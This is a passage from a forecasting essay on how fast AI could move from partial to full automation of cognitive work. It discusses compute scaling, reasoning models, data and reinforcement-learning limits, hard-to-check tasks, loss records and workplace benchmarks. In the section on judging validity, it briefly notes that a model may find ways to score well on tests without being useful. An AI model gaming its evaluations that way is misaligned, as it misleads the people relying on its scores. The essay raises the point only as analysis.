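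That is 0.5 OOMs against 0.4. The bias is small because compute grew only threefold between the two models, whereas a comparison with LSTMs covers many OOMs of growth. But Davidson is guessing how companies measure their progress, and real algorithms might depend more on scale than the invented ones. The larger figure is right for a crossing in which training runs keep growing as before, but too high for one with constant compute.

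The Claude figures are some evidence that recent progress depends less on scale than the LSTM comparison suggests. If most software gains required much larger training runs, models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP should not have set records in 2026. The difference could be because Gundlach and colleagues' study covers innovations only through 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning.

### Cheaper work and a wider range of work

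Software progress can mean that AI learns to do new tasks, or that it does familiar ones with less compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates the two in a model of AI research. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can do. Efficiency is the research output per unit of compute on the tasks AI has already taken over. The compute in this model is for running AI systems, not for training them.

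Suppose there are L human researchers, and the available chips can run AI equivalent to X more. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, two limits apply:

research capacity ≤ L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

research capacity ≤ L + X

The constant σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less work on another. Tadepalli's central value is 0.61, so unautomated tasks limit the gains from automating the rest. If AI can do 20 percent of tasks, research capacity is at most 1.8 times that of the human researchers alone, however cheap AI becomes. At 50 percent the limit is 5.9 times, and at 90 percent it is about 370 times.

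Reaching the higher limits takes a lot of AI labour. If 100 researchers have AI equivalent to another 100, their combined capacity can't exceed 200 researchers, even if the AI can do every task. Expanding the range of tasks AI can do and increasing the amount of AI labour can't replace each other.

Davidson's gap measures only capability, because its thresholds are defined by what AI can readily perform. Lower running costs can make it profitable to use AI for a task, but beyond that they mostly let the same chips replace more people. A forecaster who treats every fall in the cost of AI as movement along the effective-compute axis will therefore overestimate how fast AI crosses the gap.

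Tadepalli's main measure of efficiency shows how easily this could happen. It tracks the compute needed to run a model that gets a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Adjusted for better hardware, that compute falls about 3.2-fold a year. This rate is close to estimates of software progress in training, but a model that gets the same score with a third of the compute doesn't necessarily have any new abilities. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the gain in running efficiency to distillation of ever-better frontier models into small ones. If so, much of the fall in compute comes from progress at the frontier and shouldn't count as a separate source of it.

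A single axis can still work if capability and efficiency rise together in a fixed proportion. Tadepalli's equations have this property, since one level of technology determines both:

share of tasks left for people = technology^(−μ)

efficiency = constant × technology^η

Flatter scaling would mean a smaller μ, but η might not change. In that case, AI would keep getting cheaper at the same rate but take on new tasks more slowly, and a single number for effective compute could no longer describe both trends.

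For AI research, a moderate fall in μ might not matter much at first. Tadepalli compares each kind of progress with the rate needed for software progress to keep accelerating without more chips. At the central estimates, capability is improving at 3.45 times the required rate and efficiency at 1.07 times. Halving the capability figure would still leave it at about 1.7, so efficiency would remain the tighter constraint.

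However, the capability figure is hard to rely on. Tadepalli derives it from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes with 50 percent success. In the central case, each doubling of the time horizon automates 60 percent of the research work left for people. That conversion comes from the lengths of 96 test tasks, and real research may include many more long tasks. The conversion also covers only AI research, whereas Davidson's gap covers all cognitive work.

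### Training compute and thinking time

Developers can also get better results from a trained model by letting it work longer on each problem, as reasoning models do. Other systems make many attempts and keep the best. Unlike training, which uses compute once, longer thinking uses extra compute on every task.

In 2023, Davidson judged that longer thinking could reduce the training compute needed for full automation by 1 to 3 OOMs, from 10^36 FLOP to between 10^33 and 10^35. If the 20 percent threshold stays at 10^32, the gap shrinks from 4 OOMs to between 1 and 3. If longer thinking lowers both thresholds equally, the gap stays at 4 OOMs and AI reaches both sooner.

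Measurements so far are near the bottom of Davidson's range. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Ho and Berg that the shift to reasoning models was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute (1 OOM), but made models much more expensive to run.

A comparison of Claude models gives a similar figure. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, according to Radar Digital, so pretraining explains little of the difference between them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* scores the original 3.5 at 1.81, the October 2024 version (often called 3.6) at 1.97, and 3.7 with long thinking at 2.22. On the paper's average slope, 1 OOM of training compute raises the score by 0.39. The total gain of 0.41 equals about 1.1 OOMs of training compute, and the last step, which introduced long thinking, equals about 0.6.

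The size of the improvement in OOMs again depends on the slope used: going from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 is worth 0.9 OOMs with the Llama 2 slope and 1.5 with the Llama 3.1 slope. Anthropic also changed the later stages of training between versions, so even this last improvement can't be attributed entirely to longer thinking.

OpenAI's models show that the later stages of training and longer thinking can outweigh better pretraining. GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than the reasoning model o3, but scored 137 on Anthropic's internal capability index, against 149 for o3. These scores come from different evaluation settings, so the exact difference is uncertain.

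These comparisons don't show how far longer thinking can replace training compute, because they cover one change in how developers build models and mostly test problems with clear answers. There should be a limit, because the number of attempts needed rises as a model's success rate falls. If a model solves a problem in 1 percent of independent attempts and a reliable checker can recognise a correct answer, about 230 attempts give a 90 percent chance of success. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, it needs about 23,000. If it never succeeds, more attempts don't help. Without a reliable checker, extra attempts help less, since the system also has to pick the right answer. This is a bigger problem for much paid work, such as deciding on a company's strategy, than for mathematics or programming.

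Cost sets another limit. Suppose a person does a task for $50 and AI does it badly for 50 cents. Developers can let the AI use up to 100 times as much compute before it costs as much as the person. If it needs 1,000 times as much to do the task well, it doesn't meet Davidson's definition of "readily perform", because using it wouldn't be profitable. Cheaper chips and more efficient models would raise this limit over time.

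Longer thinking also uses chips that could run more copies. If each task takes ten times as much compute, the same chips can do only a tenth as many tasks at once. In Tadepalli's terms, developers trade efficiency for capability. Chips are most likely to run short after a cut of 3 OOMs in training compute, because the world would reach the lower threshold with fewer chips and need more of them for each task.

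If longer thinking adds a fixed amount of capability, flatter returns to training would make it worth more OOMs of training compute. Halving the slope would make a gain worth 2 OOMs worth 4. But the gap between partial and full automation would also double, from 4 OOMs to 8, so longer thinking would still cover only half of it.

Forecasters also have to avoid counting longer thinking twice. Every model that raised the frontier in *A Rosetta Stone* after October 2024 was a reasoning model, so estimates of software progress based on such scores may already include some of the benefit of longer thinking. Someone who assumes fast software progress and also lowers the full-automation threshold by an OOM to account for longer thinking could be using the same improvement both to cross the gap faster and to narrow it.

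## Data and training environments as a second requirement

Training an AI system also requires data or environments to learn from, which better algorithms and longer thinking don't supply. An environment is a setting in which the system can act and receive a score, such as a game or a set of programming problems with tests. Davidson lists as a limitation that the 2023 model includes software and compute as inputs but not data or training environments. Davidson suggests that a fuller framework might define a "FLOP-data gap", which developers could cross with more compute or with more and better data.

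He expected takeoff to be slower than the model predicts if data accumulates slowly, and faster if it accumulates quickly. Rising investment and help from AI could increase the supply of data as well as compute, but high-quality data was not already doubling every one to three years.

Davidson lengthened his expected takeoff by about 30 percent to account for things the model leaves out, including gathering data and delays in deploying AI. His personal median is still about three years, partly because he also gave more probability to a sudden jump in capability. The change is much larger in the slow scenarios, where his 90th percentile is 20 years, compared with 12.5 in the simulation.

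### Full automation as a curve

With compute as the only requirement, full automation is a point on a line. With two requirements it becomes a curve, made up of every combination of compute and data that is enough. The scaling law for loss can show the shape of that curve if it has separate terms for model size and data:

loss = E + P × N^(−α) + Q × D^(−β)

Here N is the number of model parameters, D is the amount of training data, and P, Q, α and β are constants. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D. The earlier formula, with a single term for compute, assumes developers can always increase N and D together in the best proportion.

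Suppose the model-size and data terms are both 0.50 at the 20 percent threshold, so the removable loss is 1.00, and each tenfold increase in model size (N) or data (D) halves the corresponding term. The table shows what happens if data stops growing and all the extra compute goes into a larger model.

| Extra compute | Removable loss if model and data grow together | Removable loss if data stays fixed |
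|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 OOM | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 2 OOMs | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 3 OOMs | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| 4 OOMs | 0.25 | 0.53 |

With fixed data, no amount of compute brings the removable loss below 0.50. The two columns are close after 1 OOM, so the shortage would be easy to miss. None of the constants changes, and more data would bring the loss back to the values in the first column. But by the fourth OOM, someone who sees only compute and loss would conclude that scaling had become much flatter, or that the floor E was higher than expected. To tell a data shortage from flatter scaling, developers would have to train models with the same compute and different amounts of data.

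Now suppose full automation requires a removable loss of 0.25. These combinations all reach it, except the last:

| Data, compared with the start | Model size, compared with the start | Extra compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 26 times | 4.4 OOMs |
| 100 times | 100 times | 4.0 OOMs |
| 30 times | 670 times | 4.3 OOMs |
| 20 times | 2,600 times | 4.7 OOMs |
| 12 times | 170,000 times | 6.3 OOMs |
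| 10 times | No size is enough | No limit |

Compute can replace data only within a narrow range. With a fifth of the ideal amount of data, the gap grows by 0.7 OOMs, which is small compared with the other uncertainties in Davidson's estimate. With an eighth, it grows by 2.3 OOMs, and with a tenth, no amount of compute can close it. These numbers depend on the constants I assumed for the example, and training on the same data several times would relax the limit a little. But any formula of this kind has a minimum amount of data below which no amount of compute is enough.

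Developers would need data to grow quickly to stay on the best row. Under the scaling rule in the *Takeoff speeds report*, data has to grow half as fast as compute, measured in OOMs. If physical compute grows by 0.6 OOMs a year, as in the earlier software example, data has to grow by 0.3 OOMs a year, or double every year. Davidson gave a range of growth rates that he said high-quality data was not reaching, and doubling every year is at the fast end of that range.

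If data doubles only every three years and physical compute still grows by 0.6 OOMs a year, reaching a removable loss of 0.25 takes 10.7 years and 6.4 OOMs more compute. With enough data, it would take 6.7 years and 4 OOMs. Both estimates leave out software progress.

Without software progress, the data requirement becomes extreme. A training run of 10^36 FLOP would be 20 billion times as large as *GATE*'s estimate for the largest run at the beginning of 2025. With the same ratio of data to model size, it would need about 140,000 times as much data, which is far more text than people have ever published. Software progress reduces the data requirement if the new algorithms learn more from each example, but not if they only make each operation cheaper.

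In Patel and Han's experiments, better datasets saved more compute than better models did, which suggests that a smaller amount of good data can replace a larger amount of poor data. Most estimates of software progress already include better datasets, so a forecaster who adds a separate data requirement would first have to remove their contribution from the software estimate.

### Why learning from rewards takes more compute

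Developers can also have AI produce training material, known as synthetic data. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the text it learns from during training. It attempts a problem, a checker scores the attempt, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the successful ones. Developers therefore mainly have to supply problems and a way to score the answers.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure how models improve with reinforcement learning. Most of the experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. In each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 48 problems. The training signal for an attempt is its score minus the average score for that problem. If a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts succeed,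 the average is 0.25, so each success gets +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25.

One pass through the problems produces more than 800,000 attempts. Each can be about 14,000 tokens long, so a pass can generate up to 12 billion tokens of new text. The scarce input here is problems with reliable answers, not text.

There are two reasons to expect less learning per operation than in pretraining. In these experiments, the model may write 14,000 tokens to get one score, instead of getting feedback on every token. The model also learns nothing from a problem if all 16 attempts get the same score, because every difference from the average is then zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of this is

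p^16 + (1 − p)^16

Reinforcement learning methods that compare attempts at the same problem get no training signal when every attempt receives the same score. With 16 attempts, the chance of this is about 1 in 33,000 for a problem the model solves half the time, 85 percent for one it solves 1 percent of the time, and 98 percent for one it solves 0.1 percent of the time. Most of the compute spent on very hard problems is therefore wasted until the model starts to solve them more often.

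Davidson's evidence on this came from before developers routinely trained language models this way. The *Takeoff speeds report* compares AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the strategy game StarCraft II, with GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT language model:

| System | Parameters | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | 139 million | About 2 × 10^23 FLOP |
| GPT-1 | 117 million | About 10^19 FLOP |

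AlphaStar took about 20,000 times as much compute to train as a language model of nearly the same size (4.3 OOMs more). Davidson attributed part of the difference to AlphaStar's longer horizon length. AlphaStar's training data was also noisier, and it learned by playing against a league of other versions of itself. Davidson thought the difference was typical of reinforcement learning. If some valuable tasks need a system trained like AlphaStar and others need only a language model of the same size, the effective-compute gap would be more than 4 OOMs.

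The comparison holds model size constant, but not ability. AlphaStar could beat nearly all human players at its game, while GPT-1 was not good enough at anything to replace a paid worker. Some of AlphaStar's extra compute went toward that difference in skill.

AlphaStar's figure is also a poor guide to how much compute reinforcement learning needs today, because developers now start from a pretrained language model that already encodes a great deal of knowledge. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for its reasoning model R1-Zero, or 3.75 percent of the compute used for pretraining.

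When reinforcement learning is such a small part of the total, developers can increase it with little additional compute. Suppose pretraining takes 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes 3.75. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold raises total compute by only 0.12 OOMs. A second tenfold increase adds 0.54 OOMs, and a third adds 0.91. If each tenfold increase improves the model by the same amount, the first yields about seven times as much improvement per OOM of total compute as the third.

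This would look like flatter scaling even though the returns to reinforcement learning hadn't changed. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, according to Khatri and colleagues, and xAI made a similar jump between Grok-3 and Grok-4. Part of the progress in those years may have come from an increase that developers can't repeat at the same price, which could affect forecasts based on recent models.

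### The ceiling on reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve:

pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (midpoint ÷ compute)^B)

The midpoint is the amount of compute that gives half the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Their best training recipe had a pass-rate ceiling of 0.61. If the model starts at 0.21 and B is 1, the pass rate is 0.41 at the midpoint, 0.57 with ten times as much compute and 0.606 with a hundred times as much. Another tenfold increase adds less than half a percentage point.

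The formula applies to a fixed model and fixed training data, so it resembles the fixed-data column in the table of losses. Adding compute in these experiments meant going through the same problems again. The longest run on the 8-billion-parameter model had 7,400 steps of 48 problems each, which is almost seven passes through the whole set.

A plateau can have causes other than a lack of problems. Computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger model and some ways of turning scores into updates also raised it. The order of the problems mostly affected how quickly the model approached the ceiling.

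Improvements that raise the ceiling don't fit Davidson's framework well, because he treats software progress as a multiplier on compute. No amount of compute would have brought the pass rate to 0.55 before the change in precision, whereas afterwards, on the example curve, about six times the midpoint compute is enough. No finite multiplier describes that change, at least for a fixed model and fixed data.

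A ceiling is also hard to predict before training reaches it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a straight line plotted against the logarithm of compute. Both fit the measured data almost perfectly, and the plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond what most budgets allow. On the example curve, a straight line through the midpoint with the same slope predicts a pass rate of 0.64 after one more OOM of compute and 0.87 after two, while the S-shaped curve predicts 0.57 and 0.61.

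Khatri and colleagues fitted their curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and it closely matched the results up to 100,000. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* likewise finds predictions in mathematics highly reliable up to twice the compute, with more variation in coding and planning. But a factor of two is only 0.3 OOMs, and Davidson's gap is 4 OOMs. A developer can use these studies to help plan the next training run, but they don't show whether reinforcement learning will keep improving models all the way to full automation.

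Experiments with a fixed model probably make the ceiling look more restrictive than it is for developers. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size rises predictably with training compute. A developer with a much larger budget would therefore train a larger model instead of continuing to spend on one that had stopped improving. New problems would help too, but somebody has to create them and make sure the scoring is right.

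### Work that is hard to check

Reinforcement learning and repeated attempts at a problem both work best when there is a reliable way to check the results. Business strategy and research planning usually lack one. Even after months, people may disagree about whether a plan worked and why. If AI improves fastest where checking is easy, it will learn this kind of work among the last. Extra compute would then bring large gains on easily checked tasks but small gains on the tasks that separate partial from full automation.

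In *AI Takeoff*, Bodkin (2026) applies this argument to AI research, which he divides into three steps. First, researchers, human or AI, run small experiments and use their judgement to choose good ones. They then repeat the best result at full scale, where only part of the gain, which Bodkin calls *transfer*, may carry over. Finally, a better full-scale score may or may not make the model more useful in practice, and he calls the strength of that connection *validity*.

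Suppose a small experiment shows a gain of 10 points, 60 percent of that gain carries over to full scale, and half of what carries over has real value. If these factors multiply, the real gain is 3 points. Perfect transfer to full scale would raise it to 5 points, and raising it further would require better validity, meaning that a larger share of the gain has real value.

AI can practise predicting whether results from small experiments will transfer to large ones, because developers can run the large experiment and check the prediction. Judging validity, or whether a test measures the real goal, is harder to learn because the real goal is difficult to measure, a model may find ways to score well without being useful, and some tests have to take place in the real world.

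In Bodkin's main scenario, each year of progress at the 2025 pace improves AI's judgement about transfer by 3 standard deviations, but its judgement about validity by only 0.5. A median researcher would reach about the top 0.1 percent of the field with a gain of 3 standard deviations, but only about the top 31 percent with a gain of 0.5.

| Yearly improvement in judging validity | AI that beats top experts |
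|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | February 2029 |
| 3 standard deviations | June 2027 |

The faster rate comes from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project forecast on which Bodkin based his model. Slowing one skill to a sixth of its former rate delays the result by only 20 months, partly because a "year of progress" takes less calendar time as research speeds up. If research runs at four times the 2025 pace, for example, judgement about validity improves by 2 standard deviations in a calendar year.

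The figure of 0.5 is an assumption, so the model is best read as a test of how much validity matters. The model also assumes that compute grows at a fixed 180 percent a year, regardless of AI progress. It covers only AI research, where results are easier to measure than in much of the economy. A lag in hard-to-check tasks could therefore widen Davidson's gap by more than Bodkin's dates suggest.

There is some evidence of such a lag. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, measuring the length of task that AI completes with 80 percent success. For the same models, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the difference to real work being much messier than benchmark tasks. The extrapolation could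 also be wrong, and the companies' tasks may differ from the benchmarks in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole difference to poor checking.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but that they release software only moderately faster and it is unclear how much users have gained. He expects AI to take over any task that people understand well enough to specify, leaving people the essential work between those tasks that is hard to formalise. By Davidson's definition, AI would not reach full automation while people still had to do that work, even if it could do every task anyone had specified.

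### How quickly checking could improve

Work that is hard to check now may become easier to check. Suppose an expert charges $100 to grade an attempt at a consulting project. Grading 800,000 attempts, about as many as in one pass in Khatri and colleagues' experiments, would cost $80 million. If an AI could grade each attempt for $1, the cost would fall to $800,000, and training on such projects would become much more practical.

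The grader would have to be very accurate, however. Suppose 1 percent of the model's attempts are good, and the grader accepts all of those but also 2 percent of the bad ones. Only about a third of the accepted attempts are then good, so training mostly rewards bad work. If the grader accepts only 0.1 percent of the bad attempts, about 91 percent of the accepted ones are good. A seemingly small improvement in grading accuracy could therefore suddenly turn a poor training signal into a useful one. The hardest tasks need the most accurate graders because good attempts at them are rarest.

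AI may also get better at hard-to-check work without practising on it directly. Khatri and colleagues found that gains on their training problems carried over to a separate mathematics competition, although those problems are also mathematical and easy to score. MIT Sloan's *How will AI automation hit* describes research in which AI improved across many workplace tasks. This is some evidence against a sharp divide between tasks that AI can practise and tasks it can't, but progress could still be slower on the hardest tasks.

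The other possible source of data is the use of AI. Bodkin quotes the writer Tom Reed's view that, outside coding, most of the data needed for superintelligence will become available only as companies deploy AI throughout the economy. This suggests that data will be scarcest before AI is widely useful. If the amount of work AI does then triples each year, and the records of that work grow in proportion, the data would double about every eight months. That is faster than the yearly doubling in the earlier example, so the data shortage could ease during takeoff.

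Developers would still need access to the records, many of which belong to their customers, and some way to tell which work was good. Having more users also wouldn't make slow results arrive sooner. If a strategy takes a year to succeed or fail, developers have to wait a year for the first scores, even if a thousand companies each try a different AI-written strategy at once. A three-year takeoff would leave time for about three rounds of learning from such results.

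## Measurements of the slope and of the share of work AI can do

The argument so far for a wider gap depends on scaling being flatter than Davidson assumed. In late 2024 many people thought they had evidence of this, but figures OpenAI published two years later make that evidence look much weaker.

### Reports of a slowdown

In November 2024, news outlets reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had left OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and many users found it only slightly better than much cheaper models.

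These claims came from employees' accounts, benchmark scores and users' impressions. People outside the companies couldn't see how pretraining loss had changed with compute, so they couldn't tell whether larger runs had stopped producing worthwhile gains or developers had stopped doing them.

OpenAI made most of its progress in these years after pretraining. GPT-4.5 was the exception, as Mowshowitz notes. OpenAI scaled up pretraining for that larger model, and the loss fell to about the same level as that of GPT-5.5, a model from 2026.

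GPT-4.5 could still have been a poor investment. A larger pretraining run can lower loss as much as the scaling law predicts and yet improve the product less per dollar than reinforcement learning. That is a good reason to spend the money elsewhere, but it isn't evidence that the slope has changed.

### OpenAI's loss record

The figures Pachocki published in November 2026 cover 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested all of them on the same text, taken from its own codebase and kept out of their training data.

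Cotra, Denain and their colleague Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the losses, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which gives the sevenfold acceleration. Getting from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate. Other ways of fitting the trend give accelerations of four to ten times, according to Techkoll.

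OpenAI acknowledges that the test text is small. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but doesn't rule out. The text is also all code, so a developer could lower the loss by training on more code without making the model better at anything else. Ivanov's work on open-weight models eases this concern somewhat, because he got similar results whether he measured loss on code, web text or other pretraining data.

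Kaplan published Anthropic's record in December 2026. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different text, so their losses aren't directly comparable.

### Why a faster fall doesn't mean a steeper slope

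The rate at which loss falls is a product of two things:

fall in loss per year = fall in loss per OOM × OOMs added per year

Cotra and Denain point out that standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown in 2026. For loss to fall seven times as fast, OpenAI must have added OOMs much faster or reduced loss more with each one.

The LessWrong commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues for the first explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the base model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements it had accumulated, and then used compute that had been available for some time. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation.

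Suppose each OOM of effective compute added to pretraining lowers loss by 0.05. If a company adds 1 OOM every year, loss falls by 0.05 a year. If it instead adds nothing for two years and 3 OOMs in the third, loss stays flat for two years and then falls by 0.15 in the third. A chart of loss over time would show a sharp acceleration in the second case, even though each OOM lowered loss by the same amount.

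Anthropic's smoother curve fits this explanation, because a company whose loss kept falling through 2024 and 2025 would have had less of a backlog to clear.

The measured slope also depends on whether the axis shows effective or physical compute. If a better algorithm lets a company reach a lower loss with the same chips, the company has moved along the effective-compute curve. On a physical-compute axis, it appears to have got more from each operation, even if adding chips helps no more than before. OpenAI didn't publish the training compute of its 13 models, so its record isn't enough to determine the slope on either axis. Davidson has asked AI companies to publish data on how much compute their new algorithms save at different scales, which would help.

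### Capability scores over the same period

Scores on capability tests rose steadily through the years when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. In Epoch AI's record of frontier scores, o3 scored 147.1 in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1 in December, a gain of about one point a month. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 in March 2026, a gain of 1.2 points a month since December, but three months is too short a period to tell whether progress sped up.

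Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning.

METR's tentative explanation, that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, could account for this. According to Techkoll, METR thinks the balance between that skill and the quality of the underlying model has shifted over time at OpenAI. Scores could stay on trend if models were getting better at using long outputs in 2024 and 2025, and that progress slowed just as pretraining sped up.

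The overall trend can also hide differences between companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's scores started rising about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and the blogger nostalgebraist suspects that both changes came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later. If so, the second speed-up would be little evidence about whether a third is coming.

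Epoch AI found no speed-up in AI progress on WeirdML V2, a test where models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Epoch suggests this may be because reinforcement learning hasn't concentrated on working under such tight limits. Forecasters who used only this test would see much steadier progress than those who used the study's other three measures.

### Measuring the slope directly

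To measure the slope, a developer would train models of several sizes with the same recipe and score them on the same tasks. Differences in the scores would then come from compute rather than better algorithms.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* came close to this in 2025 with Meta's Llama models. Converted from e-folds to OOMs, its slopes are:

| Family | Capability points per OOM of training compute |
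|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.46 |
| Llama | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.28 |

The slope for Llama 3.1, the newest family, is 40 percent lower than for Llama 2. If every part of Davidson's estimate changed in proportion, a gap of 4 OOMs would become 6.7. The lower slope is probably the best direct evidence for flatter scaling, but it isn't strong. Each family has only a few models, and Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 result. Meta also trained the models in each family on the same or similar amounts of text. The slopes therefore mostly measure the gain from making a model larger with little extra data, which is smaller than the gain from increasing model size and data together.

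In 2026, Patel and Han trained models with several compute budgets and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. They couldn't use loss because they were comparing different training datasets. They mainly wanted to know how much compute each improvement saved, but scores from several budgets can also be used to measure the slope.

The largest of those runs used 10^19 FLOP, seven OOMs less than a run of 10^26. Patel and Han think that careful data selection might matter less in large models, which have enough capacity to absorb poor data. They also argue that the main benefit of better model designs may have been to make very large runs possible, since older designs became unstable or ran out of memory. Experiments with small models can't show that benefit, because extending an old design's curve misses the point where training breaks down.

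Two OpenAI models allow a very rough comparison at large scale. GPT-4.5, the larger pretraining effort, scored 137, and GPT-4o scored 127. The slope is 10 points per OOM if GPT-4.5 took ten times as much compute, and about 7 if it took thirty times as much. The models also differ in their algorithms and later training, so even the correct ratio wouldn't isolate the effect of compute.

None of these measurements is expressed as the share of paid cognitive work gained per OOM, the unit used to calculate Davidson's gap, so they neither confirm nor rule out a gain of 20 percentage points per OOM.

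### How much work AI can do now

Davidson's test for the 20 percent threshold is whether AI could readily add about $10 trillion a year to the economy. His starting point is that AI could have added $500 billion in 2022. If that figure doubled every two years, it would be $2 trillion in 2026, or 4 percent of what the world pays for labour. If it doubled every year, it would be $8 trillion, or 16 percent. These estimates are rough because the starting value and the growth rates are guesses.

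Davidson's compute thresholds give a lower estimate of the share of tasks AI can do. A 2026 training run of 10^26 FLOP counts as somewhere between 7 × 10^28 and 5 × 10^30 FLOP of effective compute, depending on how fast software has improved. On the curve in the Full Takeoff Model, AI at the top of that range can do about 6 percent of tasks, and AI at the bottom can't do any. Zero is plainly wrong, because current models write much of the code at many companies. Either software has improved faster than the low estimate, or Davidson set the thresholds for easy tasks too high.

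There is more evidence about AI research than about other work. The 2025 recalibration of Davidson's model estimated that the systems of late 2024 could do 1 to 10 percent of AI research tasks. It relied partly on a METR test of research engineering, in which the best models scored about as well as human experts who had worked for four hours. In the recalibration's central scenario, AI would pass 10 percent by the end of 2025 and 20 percent by the end of 2026.

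That forecast looks about right or slightly low. Davidson now believes that AI labour has already made AI research about twice as fast. Under Tadepalli's limit on research capacity, a doubling requires AI to do at least 24 percent of tasks if σ has its central value of 0.61. The minimum is 13 percent if σ is 0.8 and 38 percent if σ is 0.3. The true share could be well above the minimum, because research also needs compute, so doubling the labour alone normally less than doubles the speed.

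Company data are harder to convert into a share of tasks. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) tracks how much the company's researchers use AI agents, how the cost of the agents compares with that of human labour, and how many experiments and code changes result. But a researcher who runs five times as many experiments hasn't necessarily handed 80 percent of the job to AI. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also finds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

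Even if AI could do most programming, that alone wouldn't take it to 20 percent of all cognitive work. If software is 5 percent of cognitive work by pay and AI can do 80 percent of it, that contributes 4 percentage points. The other 16 would have to come from the remaining 95 percent of work, so AI would need to do about a sixth of that.

### Tests built from paid work

Two tests from 2025 cover a much wider range of jobs, and their results look contradictory.

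OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as law, nursing and engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Other professionals compared the AI's result with a human expert's without knowing which was which. When OpenAI published the test in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the human in just under 48 percent of comparisons. GPT-5.2 reached 71 percent that December.

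The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, has 240 complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game design and video. Half of them took a person more than 11 hours. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's. At launch in October 2025, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects.

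The fields differ, but much of the contrast could come from the size of the pieces of work. Suppose a project has ten parts and one bad part ruins the result. If AI does each part acceptably 70 percent of the time, it completes 0.7^10, or about 3 percent, of projects. At 90 percent per part it completes 35 percent, and at 97 percent it completes 74 percent.

Davidson's tasks are the smallest pieces of work, so GDPval is the closer match. But he also requires that it be profitable to hand the task to AI. If someone has to spend an hour writing the instructions and another hour checking the result, the task may not qualify even if AI wins a blind comparison. GDPval's tasks come with clear instructions and the necessary files, so a score of 71 percent could correspond to a much smaller share of real work.

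According to METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. With that discount, an AI that passes 80 percent of the tests would produce usable work about 40 percent of the time. METR adds that human feedback or better instructions might make some of the rejected work usable.

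Naam argues that the difference between benchmarks and real work is growing. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80 percent success grew much more slowly than extrapolations from benchmarks predicted. If that continues, benchmark scores will increasingly overstate the slope as well as the level.

The launch scores of GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are over a year old, and the models of late 2026 are much stronger than the ones tested. AI can probably do more than 20 percent of the tasks in AI research now. For cognitive work as a whole, any estimate from about 5 to 30 percent is defensible.

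### Why surveys give a lower figure

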